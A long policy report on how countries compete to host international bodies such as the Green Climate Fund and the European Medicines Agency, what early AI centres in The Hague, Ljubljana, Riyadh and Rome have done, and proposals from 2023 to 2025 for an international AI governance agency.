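The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries to cut emissions and adapt to climate change. In April 2012 six countries offered to host it: Germany (Bonn), Mexico (Mexico City), Namibia (Windhoek), Poland (Warsaw), Switzerland (Geneva) and South Korea, which proposed Songdo, a new business district in the city of Incheon. The parties to the UN climate convention had set the criteria, which included giving the fund legal personality, privileges and immunities, and financial and administrative support (Global Environment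 Facility, *Six countries bid to host Green Climate Fund*, 2012).

Germany offered to spend up to €75.5 million on a new office building in Bonn for the Green Climate Fund (German Environment Ministry, *German government applies for Bonn to accommodate the Green Climate Fund*, 2012). *Songdo to host UN climate fund* (Kim, 2012) reports that South Korea promised a $40 million trust fund for developing countries and $7 million towards the Green Climate Fund's running costs through 2019. South Korea also offered the fund 15 floors of a 33-storey tower. The offers are hard to compare because most of Germany's money would have gone into a building, while South Korea had almost finished one.

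The fund's board had 24 members, half from developed and half from developing countries. UNFCCC's *Informe del Fondo Verde para el Clima* (2012), which contains the board's report, sets out how they chose:

1. A committee of six board members assessed each offer against the criteria. Nobody who represented a candidate country could join it.
2. The candidates checked the committee's draft for errors. The committee could not rank the offers or recommend one.
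3. If the board could not agree, its members voted in secret, and the country with the least support dropped out after each round.
4. The board then adopted the winner by consensus.

The rules barred bidding countries from the committee but did not stop them from voting in the ballot. Germany, Mexico and Poland each had a board member, while South Korea had only the alternate for China's member.

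Songdo won on 20 October after five rounds. The board kept the results of each round secret, according to Williams's *South Korea to host Green Climate Fund* (2012), so explanations of the result are partly guesswork. Devex's *South Korea wins Green Climate Fund* reported that both China and the United States had backed the bid. Parnell, in *South Korea selected to host Green Climate Fund*, understood that the Americans wanted the fund some distance from the UN climate secretariat in Bonn. South Korea's president came to the meeting to lobby in person.

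Regional balance probably mattered too. Before the vote, the World Resources Institute's *Why Is Choosing a Host Country for the Green Climate Fund* noted that the vast majority of climate funds and institutions were in developed countries, and that choosing a developing one would send a strong signal. South Korea was one of the few bidders that belonged to the developing group on the fund's board but could pay as much as a rich country.

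### Amsterdam and the medicines agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, had to leave London because of Brexit. Nineteen cities offered to host it in 2017. Unlike the other two bodies, it already had nearly 900 employees, who could refuse to move.

In September, when all the bids were public, the agency asked its staff which cities they would move to, and 92 percent answered. *EMA Warns of Major Staff Losses in HQ Relocation* (Mezher, 2017) reported the agency's conclusion that it could lose between 19 and 94 percent of its workforce, depending on the city. The agency did not name the cities at first, but its later analysis confirmed which five were best for keeping staff, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Discloses Staff’s Preferred Host Cities*. RAPS's *EMA Headquarters to Move to Amsterdam* names the three that staff rated lowest. The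 expected effects below draw partly on Fierce Biotech's *EMA warns Brexit may permanently damage its capabilities*.

| Cities | Staff the agency expected to keep | Expected effect on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Milan, Vienna | Up to 81 percent | Core work continues; some public health projects slow down for a few years |
| Five others | 51–60 percent | Patients wait longer for new medicines; recovery within five years |
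| One other | 48 percent | Between the rows above and below |
| Eight others; staff rated Warsaw, Bucharest and Sofia lowest | Less than 30 percent | The agency can no longer function |

The survey recorded what employees said they intended to do, and those who preferred Amsterdam had a reason to exaggerate their unwillingness to move to Sofia. But it proved too optimistic about Amsterdam, the winner and the staff's favourite city. In August 2018 the agency expected to lose 30 percent of its staff before the move, compared with 19 percent in the survey's best case, and it cut back its activities further, according to Mezher (2018), in *EMA*. For a workforce of 900, the difference is about 100 people.

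Ministers from the 27 remaining EU member states chose the European Medicines Agency's new host city in November 2017. In the first round, each state gave three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. To win outright, a city needed three points from at least 14 states, according to Center for Biosimilars' *EMA Could Lose a Majority of Its Staff in Post-Brexit Relocation* (2017). No city managed this, so the top three advanced to a second round, in which Milan got 12 votes and Amsterdam 9. The final vote between those two was a 13–13 tie, and Amsterdam won the drawing of lots.

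Drawing lots between the two finalists did little harm, because both were among the five cities that staff liked best. But the voting rules allowed ministers to choose a city where the agency expected to collapse, and the staff had no say in the decision. An international centre that tested AI models would also depend on specialists who can easily find work elsewhere, and even a new centre, with no staff to lose, would have to persuade them to come.

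### A vaccine institute in Seoul

The International Vaccine Institute (IVI) is older than these contests, but its early years show what can go wrong after a country has won the right to host. The institute does research and helps developing countries to develop, test and introduce vaccines. *The Origins of The International Vaccine Institute* (Shin, 2023) is frank about the difficulties, though hardly impartial, since Shin proposed the institute and ran the feasibility study for UNDP.

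In November 1993 UNDP invited seven countries and Hong Kong to bid. The host had to provide a headquarters with laboratories and a pilot plant, at least 30 percent of the annual running costs, and the usual immunities. Six countries applied. Singapore, which had looked like a favourite, wanted a narrower institute focused on vaccine development, and wanted to own any intellectual property it produced. UNDP refused and left Singapore off the shortlist. A committee then visited Bangkok, Seoul and Beijing, graded them on a list of 35 points, and chose Seoul in June 1994.

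Funding problems began almost at once. UNDP had hinted to bidders that it would be a significant early funder, but a new head cut the relevant budget and it could pay only for its own team. The Korean education ministry maintained that the country owed only 30 percent of the operating budget, and there were few other donors in sight. Shin recalls that by 1996 some officials were avoiding face-to-face meetings, although South Korea's president had praised the project at the UN the year before. The government eventually agreed to cover the shortfall in basic costs for the first four years. The headquarters was planned for 1998 but opened in 2003.

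The institute survived and helped develop a cheap oral cholera vaccine that the World Health Organization (WHO) approved for purchase by UN agencies in 2011. By 2023 its founding agreement had 39 signatories, but the United States was not one of them. Shin thinks the most likely reason is a letter in which an executive at an American vaccine company warned the US government that the institute would help its partners "steal" vaccine technology. An AI centre that planned joint research could expect similar, and probably stronger, objections.

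Seoul's experience suggests that a bid should state who pays if the other funders don't. A pledge to cover 30 percent of a budget is less firm than it sounds, because it provides little money if nobody else contributes.

### What the host gains

Hosts often justify the expense with economic forecasts. The Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, estimated that hosting the Green Climate Fund would be worth 380 billion won a year, then about $344 million, according to The Korea Times (2012). The government expected the gains to come from hundreds of new staff, financial services, and visitors to the fund's meetings.

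Incheon's politicians made bolder predictions. *Songdo vying to host Green Climate Fund* (Yi, 2012) reported an expected benefit of 100 trillion won, equal to 250 years of benefits at the mayor's figure of 400 billion won a year. Organisers predicted 300 to 500 staff initially and up to 8,000 later, and the mayor expected the fund to rival the International Monetary Fund.

*Incheon Emerges as a Global Financial Hub* (Han, 2026) reported that about 400 people worked at the Songdo headquarters in August 2026. The initial staffing estimate was about right, but the long-term one was 20 times too high. The fund's projects were worth a little over $20 billion in total, whereas Korean newspapers in 2012 had written of $800 billion.

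Forecasts like this, whether for Songdo or for an old UN seat such as Geneva or Vienna, usually start with local spending by the body, its employees and its visitors. Economists then multiply that sum to account for further spending by the people who receive the money. If 400 employees each spent $60,000 a year in the city, and every dollar led to another 50 cents of spending, the total would be $36 million, about a tenth of the think tank's figure for Songdo. Conferences and new business for Korean companies would have to supply the other nine tenths, which is possible but would need evidence.

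Even a careful spending study cannot show what would have happened without the body. Other tenants might have rented the 15 floors, and the government could have spent its $47 million on something else. A better test would compare Songdo with a similar district that hosted no international body, though one might be hard to find. The source of the estimate also matters. A think tank funded by the bidding government may do honest work, but the government has little reason to publicise a low number.

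A host's gains can also shrink. In March 2026 the Green Climate Fund's board decided to open regional offices. The staffing plan in the fund's *Operationalizing GCF Regional Presence* (2026) puts 79 employees in other countries and 262 in Songdo, which is part of Incheon. Incheon is now also bidding to host the Global AI Hub, and its gains from that could shrink in the same way.

The business motive deserves some suspicion for another reason. After the 2012 vote, South Korea's finance minister said that Korean companies would be in an "advantageous position" to learn about new climate projects and take part in them. That is a natural hope for a host, but companies in the countries the fund is supposed to help may not share it.

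### Whether host money buys influence

The main objection to these contests is that a government that pays for a body may expect to influence it. Singapore's demand for the vaccine institute's patents was an unusually open example. UNDP could easily refuse because five other countries had applied, so competition between hosts can help a body resist such demands as well as tempt it to accept them.

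The host's influence can be much harder to see once the body has opened. A director who needs the host's grant next year may avoid a report that would embarrass the host, and nobody outside the office will know. This influence is therefore hard to study, but the vaccine institute's early years show how much power a host has even if all it does is pay late.

An independent governing board is the usual protection against influence by the host country. At the International Vaccine Institute, the board sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the director general (*Leadership*). South Korea, the host, named two of the first board's roughly 18 members. But the Korean scientist who had led Seoul's bid also held a seat reserved for independent experts, so counting the host's official seats can understate its presence.

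Mixed funding should make the host's money less important. South Korea's disease control agency now provides up to 30 percent of the vaccine institute's institutional funding, according to the International Vaccine Institute's *IVI and the Republic of Korea*. A limit like this protects the institute only while other donors pay their share. If they stop, the institute must shrink or ask the host for more money, which is roughly what happened in the 1990s.

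International bodies can also recruit from many countries, so that most employees don't depend on the host for their careers. The Green Climate Fund's 400 staff in Songdo come from more than 70 countries. Nearly all the vaccine institute's directors have been American, even though the United States never signed its agreement. The host still has some leverage, because foreign employees need visas and schools for their children.

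The Green Climate Fund received 47 proposals to host its regional offices and scored the eligible ones on criteria such as flight connections, international schools and work for employees' partners. As a further safeguard, it gave optional contributions from the host no weight in the score, so a rich country could not buy a higher place. Green Climate Fund's *Regional presence* (2026) records that the board still encouraged the eventual hosts to help with costs.

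Board members again made the final choice by secret ballot. They picked Panama City, Amman, Nairobi and Abidjan, with a smaller office in Suva, according to Chatterjee (2026), in *Historic step*. Panama City and Nairobi had the highest scores on the secretariat's lists for their regions, but Amman ranked last of five cities on its list and Abidjan last of three. The scoring could keep money out of the technical assessment, but the board did not have to follow the result.

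## The first AI centres with host countries, 2017 to 2025

In September 2017 the Netherlands agreed to host the first UN centre for AI. Over the next eight years Canada, France, Japan, Slovenia, Saudi Arabia and Italy, among others, began hosting AI centres with international missions. Several of these hosts, like the bidders for earlier bodies, spoke mainly of recognition.

### Crime and policing in The Hague

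The Dutch centre belongs to the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), based in Turin. When UNICRI signed the agreement, it gave the centre a wide brief to follow AI and robotics developments worldwide, train people, build an international network and contribute to policy (UNICRI, 2017). In practice its subject is narrower. UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes the work as understanding the technology "from the perspective of crime and security", mainly for government officials.

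Formally, the centre is well protected from its host country. The UN Secretary-General appoints its head, according to the Dutch government's *Host State Agreement* (2017). Lawreader's *Gastlandverdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Naties*, a fuller copy of the agreement, adds that the centre's archives are inviolable. The centre may raise money however it likes outside the Netherlands but needs official consent to do so inside the country.

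Its dependence on donors is a bigger constraint, because a centre that needs a donor for each project will struggle to do work that no donor wants to fund. UNICRI is funded entirely by voluntary contributions, according to its *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025). When the centre formally opened in July 2019, its backers were the Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and a technology company, 1QBit. Since then, the European Union has paid for work on policing, the UAE's interior ministry has supported training on child abuse cases, and OpenAI has given a grant for a UNICRI project to train teachers in AI literacy.

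The city's stated reasons for hosting were mostly about its own standing. At the opening, the deputy mayor said The Hague wanted to use its position as a city of peace and justice to help develop the law. She also hoped that more UN-related organisations would move there (UNICRI, 2019).

In June 2023 the centre and Interpol released a *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*, partly funded by the EU. The toolkit's seven resources explain the technology, set out principles for using it, and help police forces assess their readiness and the risks. INTERPOL (2023) stressed that national authorities keep "full autonomy", so police forces don't have to follow the toolkit.

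Cansu Canca of Northeastern University, whose work forms much of the toolkit's basis, explains that a police force using it must first ask whether it needs AI at all, because every new tool adds a risk. A force that cannot keep its data safe or check a system for bias should avoid ambitious projects. Bias can arise, for example, when officers have patrolled one district too heavily for years, because software that learns from their records is likely to send them back there.

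Thousands of officers have trained with the toolkit, and Canca has led a session for 60 American police chiefs, according to Northeastern University's *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically*. However, the university employs Canca, and the number of trainees is not evidence that any force rejected or changed a system as a result. The EU is now funding a follow-up in five countries, which combines training for police leaders, work on public trust, and guidance on generative AI and counter-terrorism, according to UNICRI's *AI-POL*. The European Union's *AI-POL* also lists assessments of agencies' readiness for AI and two pilot projects on transparency.

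The centre's other large project helps investigators of child sexual abuse. Its online platform describes more than 100 AI tools for this work, and over 1,200 investigators from 128 countries have used it or taken part in some way, according to UNICRI's *Regional training on AI and related technologies to law enforcement* (2026). At a three-day course in Madagascar in May 2026, 30 officers attended in person and more than 140 online. Malagasy police receive 10 to 20 reports of child abuse a day on top of their other cybercrime cases, so software that sorts the reports could save them a lot of time.

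### The Global Partnership on AI

During its G7 presidency in 2018, Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, which would do for AI what the IPCC does for climate change. France took the plan to the G7 summit in Biarritz the next year, and every member except the United States supported it. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) covers this history and links the plan to domestic interests: Montreal was a centre of AI research in a politically important province, and President Macron wanted France to have more influence in the world. Publicly, France said the panel would propose guidelines for developing AI "for the benefit of humanity".

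The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The Trump administration disliked the panel's resemblance to the IPCC, so it became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies with its own AI policy programme, lists 15 founding members, including the G7 countries, India, Mexico, South Korea and the EU.

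The OECD housed GPAI's secretariat, but CEIMIA, a centre in Montreal, and Inria, the French national institute for computer science, oversaw most of the substantive work. They organised experts into working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo, at its communications research institute NICT. Each host country paid for its own centre.

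The experts wrote reports on subjects such as how governments could use AI against climate change. But Brookings found "a dearth of useful outputs", and traced it to a disagreement about what GPAI was for. Many experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was a job for officials at bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out.

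Other member states also felt little ownership of a partnership whose centres belonged to two countries. GPAI copied the IPCC's expert groups but not the approval process that ties governments to the experts' findings. The OECD meanwhile produced work that officials could use, such as a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents.

Funding was also a problem because the founders, to attract members, had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary. Governments also find it very hard to give money to another government's centre, so other members could do little to help the centres in Montreal and Paris. Uncertain funding led to frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. In 2024 the contribution to GPAI's secretariat was €54,000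 per member. If all 29 members had paid, the total would have been just under €1.6 million, excluding what Canada, France and Japan spent on their centres.

GPAI did better as diplomacy. Its membership nearly doubled in four years, and the newcomers included Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

The agreement that kept GPAI's secretariat at the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. Members extended it by six months and asked a working group for options, according to GPAI (2024). The group proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging with the OECD's own AI work while keeping GPAI's name. Members chose the merger, which OECD (2024) announced that July at a meeting in New Delhi. The new partnership started with 44 countries. Members that did not already contribute to the OECD's core budget were to pay €20,000 a year.

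The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo survived the merger with less power. The merger terms give each centre a seat on the steering group, which prepares proposals but takes no decisions, and observer status at the plenary of member governments. The centres can propose projects and lead practical initiatives, such as a planned Lab, Incubator and Academy. Their own governments still fund them. To publish a report under the GPAI name, they need the member governments to approve it by consensus. Otherwise, they can use a separate "affiliated" brand after giving members three weeks to comment, but the partnership's budget does not cover this work.

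These terms should strengthen the link to policy, because officials who can act on the work now help choose it. They also allow any member government to keep GPAI's name off a report it dislikes.

GPAI's case alone is weak support for Brookings' broader conclusion that the UN should reuse an existing body instead of building a new one. GPAI's main problems were an unclear role and an unreliable budget, and a new programme in an existing organisation can have both.

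### The UNESCO centres in Ljubljana and Riyadh

Slovenia's centre, the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), came about partly because the country hosted a successful world congress on open educational resources in 2017. According to the Slovenian Government, its education ministry proposed the centre to UNESCO after the congress. Mitja Jermol, now IRCAI's deputy director, said instead that UNESCO had approached Slovenia because it recognised the country's potential in AI.

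Slovenian officials openly presented the centre as a source of national prestige. The government titled its announcement of Jermol's remarks *Hosting UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Centre the greatest achievement of Slovenian science* (2020), and in it the education minister called Slovenians "the pioneers in the story of artificial intelligence". The government's earlier *UNESCO-backed AI research centre to be built in Slovenia* said that the decision put the country "squarely on the map". The government also expected a more practical benefit, a firm place for the country on the international science market (*International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Ljubljana*, 2020).

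The centre's formal mandate is about research and development. Its agreement with UNESCO appears in full in Uradni list's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020), the Slovenian law that ratified it. The agreement lists eight objectives, none of which mentions safety. They include research, open technology for the UN's development goals, policy advice, training, removing gender bias from AI, and support for AI in Africa.

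Slovenia must provide "all the resources" the centre needs to function, including premises and administrative staff. The governing board can have up to nine members: one from UNESCO, up to three from other states and five from Slovenian institutions. Slovenia therefore has a majority even when every seat is filled, though outsiders could easily assume otherwise because the centre uses UNESCO's name.

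Jermol expected the centre to start inside the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research institute, and to operate independently after about two years. More than six years later, IRCAI's *News* still gave the institute as its address.

IRCAI's *AI and Ethics* describes the centre's part in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which member states adopted in November 2021. The centre hosted a regional consultation on the text, wrote the report and helped combine feedback from other regions. It has since published lists of 100 promising AI projects, on subjects from whale conservation to crop production, and launched an academic journal. It has also helped organise two international AI olympiads for young people.

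IRCAI and Amazon's cloud-computing company run a fellowship for climate start-ups. It accepted 23 start-ups in 2025, and the 2026 round offered up to $2 million in credits for Amazon's services. The start-ups get computing power they might not be able to afford, and Amazon gets potential customers who have built their products on its system.

The six-year agreement with UNESCO took effect on 1 October 2020 (IRCAI, 2020). At an anniversary event in May 2026, IRCAI celebrated a "Successful UNESCO Evaluation and Renewal" (IRCAI, 2026). UNESCO judges its centres mainly by how much they contribute to its own programme, so a renewal is good evidence that UNESCO is satisfied but weak evidence that individual projects worked.

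Saudi Arabia's International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh has a similar mandate and, under UNESCO's rules for such centres, also depends on its host for funding. According to a September 2024 announcement carried by the news agency ANI, the centre supports research, promotes awareness of AI ethics, coordinates policy and helps build skills. It also benefits its host, according to the announcement, by giving the Kingdom a larger role in reaching the UN's development goals.

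These descriptions are too general to show what the Riyadh centre has achieved. One specific activity was a session at the Global AI Summit, where it discussed AI and development with the Ljubljana centre and a third UNESCO-backed centre, Morocco's AI Movement. Such meetings may help the centres divide their work, but they are also an easy way for young institutions to look active.

### Rome and the Mattei Plan

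The AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome, which Italy runs with UNDP, opened in 2025, the year after Italy's G7 presidency. The hub brings companies from G7 countries together with African companies to work on farming, education, language technology, cybersecurity and data centres. It also has its own money to invest alongside partners in Africa.

Italy connects the hub to its Mattei Plan, a programme of investment and partnership in Africa named after the founder of the energy company Eni. UNDP reported that when a South Korean governor visited in August 2026, an adviser on the plan from the Italian prime minister's office took part, and Italian officials highlighted the plan's support for small companies and young innovators. UNDP justifies the hub by arguing that governments and traditional aid cannot spread AI by themselves, so private companies have to be at the centre. These aims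 are broadly compatible, but the hub also gives Italian companies partners and possible customers in Africa, and what suits those companies will not always be what African countries need most.

Much of the hub's work consists of helping particular businesses:

- **Computing:** NextAV, a Tunisian company in the hub's Compute Accelerator, uses AI to sharpen public satellite images. Terna, which runs Italy's electricity grid, is testing whether the images can help it to design and monitor infrastructure.
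- **Training:** Cyber 4.0, an Italian cybersecurity organisation, helps African start-ups to build security into their systems from the beginning.
- **Start-ups:** DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company, uses AI to monitor the health of crops. It has opened its underlying model so that developers elsewhere in Africa can adapt it to local plants.

UNDP says DeepLeaf's technology has reached millions of farmers, but that figure covers the company's whole reach, and DeepLeaf could have gained many of those users without the hub. Terna's project is still a proof of concept. A few good examples are not enough to judge the hub, especially since the organisation that runs the programme chose them. A proper assessment would need to cover how many companies the hub has helped, how much computing time and money they received, and how many are still in business a few years later.

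### Safety, ethics and development

Whether these centres have worked on AI safety depends on how broadly the term is defined. The Hague toolkit is meant to prevent mistakes such as police arresting the wrong person because of a biased face-recognition system, and UNICRI also lists misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists among its concerns. But testing whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon, or whether it deceives its developers, requires different skills and privileged access to the model. None of the centres made this its main job.

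GPAI probably came closest in 2023, when some of its experts proposed requiring companies to provide a reliable way to detect a model's output before releasing the model. A detector would help people recognise machine-made text and pictures, but it would not make the model itself less dangerous.

IRCAI, in Ljubljana, presented six "strategic pillars" in 2026: an academy, science and development, policy work, entrepreneurship, digital platforms and outreach. Of roughly 100 headlines on its news page late that year, one mentioned AI safety by name. It announced a research agenda for "Ethical by Design" AI as a response to the safety debate among technology executives. Headlines are a crude measure, since a project on trustworthy AI may be relevant to safety without using the word, but the count strongly suggests that safety is not one of the centre's priorities. The Rome centre's nearest equivalent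 to safety work is its cybersecurity work, which protects start-ups from attackers but does not test what AI models can do.

Timing explains part of this. Governments designed the Hague and Ljubljana centres and GPAI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when few ministers worried about what general-purpose models might soon be able to do. That explanation does not apply to the Rome hub, which opened in 2025. By then, several G7 countries had national institutes for testing advanced models, and Italy may reasonably have thought that another testing centre would be less useful than a programme for African companies.

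Access matters too, because a host can fund a training course alone but needs companies' consent to test their models. Of the seven functions, the centres in The Hague, Ljubljana, Riyadh and Rome have mostly done capacity building, while GPAI combined dialogue with a weak form of scientific assessment. This work can be worthwhile, and an institute that trains detectives shouldn't be faulted for not testing frontier models. But these centres are weak precedents for an international safety body, because they have scarcely tried to act as one.

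## Proposals for a world AI body, 2023 to 2024

The centres in The Hague, Ljubljana, Riyadh and Rome have no power over the companies that build advanced AI. In 2023, technology executives, academics and the head of the UN began to call for a body that would have such power. Many compared it to the IAEA, though they meant quite different things by the comparison.

### What an "IAEA for AI" meant

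OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post published that May, predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence, meaning future systems far beyond human-level AI. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI leaders who wrote it, wanted an international authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model, whereas the IAEA cannot restrict a country's reactors in this way.

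Companies could begin by adopting parts of this scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three leaders thought the AI systems of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would presumably have had no authority over anything OpenAI was then selling. The company therefore gave up little by making the proposal, though it may still have been sincere.

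António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters on 12 June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reported that he planned to set up an advisory body first. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, he noted that only member states could create such an agency.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, describes several other proposals. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted the UN General Assembly to have a treaty drafted for an "International AI Safety Agency", and wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an agency that would convene experts and develop technical tools. Simon Chesterman's proposed body would have drawn a "red line" at uncontrollable systems and autonomous weapons, and traced responsibility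 for any AI that went rogue.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" was vague, which probably helped the idea spread but also made broad support for it weak evidence of support for inspections. By December 2026, governments had not created an agency with the powers that OpenAI's leaders described.

### Four designs for four jobs

In July 2023 Ho and colleagues, academics and staff from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the work of international AI governance among four possible institutions. They left open whether these should be new or grow out of existing organisations, and described what could go wrong with each.

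A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to assess the technology's opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate. It would have less research to assess, since the IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite drew on 14,000 scientific papers and research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. The commission could hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more research. It could also face political difficulties, because AI risk researchers lacked the established discipline that protected climate scientists from government pressure. Ho and colleagues concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that less official panels might respond faster.

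The **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would write safety standards, help governments apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. More intrusive monitoring will be harder to negotiate. Some states would fear that rivals were cheating undetected, and others would fear that inspectors would leak their secrets. Automated monitoring of large training runs might ease the fear of leaks.

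Deciding which models such an organisation should cover is also hard, because last year's frontier model may be widely available this year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $10 million in 2025 and $1 million in 2027. Rules designed for a handful of rich companies would soon have to apply to many small ones, or stop covering the capability that had worried their drafters.

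A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves badly. Governments could also offer access as a reward for accepting stricter rules, and experts could use the systems for defensive work such as repairing security flaws in power grids. But a system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI is likely to be dangerous itself. The collaborative might have to exclude states it suspected of hostile intentions, which would conflict with its aim of broad access.

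The **AI Safety Project** would resemble CERN, with its own computing power and engineers, and access to companies' models. It could do harm by drawing safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the most advanced models, though Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments as a remedy. Some of its work would require little trust from the companies. Researchers can look for a model's weaknesses by attacking it through the same interface that customers use. They need a model's weights to study its internal workings, but an older model may be enough for that. A modest version of the project therefore looks easier to start than one might expect from the comparison with CERN.

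Of the four, only the commission had a close official counterpart by December 2026, the scientific panel that the UN created in 2025. National AI safety institutes do some of the work that Ho and colleagues proposed for the Safety Project, but they do not form a single laboratory.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Ho and colleagues left open how an organisation could persuade states to follow its standards. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed to do it through trade. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, and leave it to each country's own regulator to deal with companies. It would work roughly as follows:

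1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each writes them into its own law.
2. The IAIO audits each country to see whether it has the right laws and reliably enforces them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified country went into them at any stage of the supply chain.
4. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other important inputs to uncertified countries.
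5. After a transition period, a country must have both of these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each state prefers to let others do it. Under this scheme, a state that kept trading with a rule-breaker would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to work as intended.

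Whether a country gains by joining depends on which markets have already joined. Suppose a country's AI companies export $10 billion of products a year, and meeting the standards would cost them $2 billion. If certified countries buy 10 percent of those exports, staying out costs $1 billion in lost sales, and the country does better to ignore the IAIO. If they buy 60 percent, the loss is $6 billion and joining is clearly worthwhile. The scheme therefore needs some large markets among its founders. Trager and colleagues concede that if a small number of key markets left, others might follow in a cascade.

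They sketched three kinds of licence that the standards could require. Developers would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a figure that regulators would have to adjust as training methods improved. AI companies that used more than a certain amount of computing power would need a second kind. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third, and their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

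Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf. This would save them the cost of building a specialist agency, and other governments might find the results more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared international inspections to an outside firm's regular checks on a lift, which people trust more than a notice from the building's owner.

Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries partly because governments with leading AI companies would not want foreign inspectors to learn those companies' secrets. That makes the plan easier to accept, but it also means the international auditors would not inspect the models directly. A government that wants its own companies to win could pass good laws and enforce them leniently. The proposal would therefore judge results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does. That body sets rules against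 money laundering, scores countries on 11 outcomes, and puts those with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Its assessors can count prosecutions and seizures, but it is less obvious what an assessor would count to show that a country had prevented an AI disaster.

The proposal excludes military AI. Even for civilian AI, Trager and colleagues doubted whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. They suggested reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear states. Another option was a private non-profit organisation like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names.

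The IAIO's proponents hoped that a global summit would set milestones and that states would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of the summit. Governments held an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, but by December 2026 they had not agreed to found an IAIO.

Later papers kept the goal of binding oversight but changed the method. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) returns to direct monitoring by an international agency. The agency would begin with remote, cryptographic checks, which could in principle confirm that a data centre was following a rule without exposing the model. In time, states might also admit auditors to run tests on site. If the remote checks work, they would weaken the case for auditing only governments to protect secrecy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional safety treaty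 instead.

### The wider range of proposals

Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions in *International AI Institutions*. The most ambitious would have concentrated enormous power. Under Miotti's plan, for example, one international consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and everyone else would have to stop training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Mulgan and others made a more modest proposal for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a database of incidents and a register of important systems, and publish an annual report.

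Proposals for enforcing standards or restrictions were particularly common, while relatively few dealt with emergency response. This imbalance is strange, because a hotline or warning system would be useful even if every attempt at prevention failed, and states would find it far easier to agree on one than on inspections.

An older proposal took more account of what governments would accept. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also proposed an organisation called the IAIO in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), first presented in 2018. They thought a body with binding powers would regulate better, but that states would not yet agree to one. Their IAIO would therefore start as a forum for discussion and gain authority later if support grew. They wanted a neutral country to host it, to limit political conflict. Fischer and Wenger similarly proposed a "neutral hub" for AI research that like-minded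 states could found and later open to everyone. A neutral host would be hard to find, since most countries with the money to host such a body have commercial or military ties to one of the leading AI powers.

Maas and Villalobos also point out that founding an institution is only one of five approaches to governing AI internationally. States can instead rely on the foreign effects of domestic laws, apply existing international law, adapt existing bodies, or invent something without precedent. One suggested adaptation was to change the mandate or composition of IRCAI, the UNESCO centre in Ljubljana, so that it could take a stronger role in governance. That would have been a very large change, given IRCAI's record so far.

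### One central body or several

All these designs raise the question of whether one organisation should do most of the work. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for answers in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

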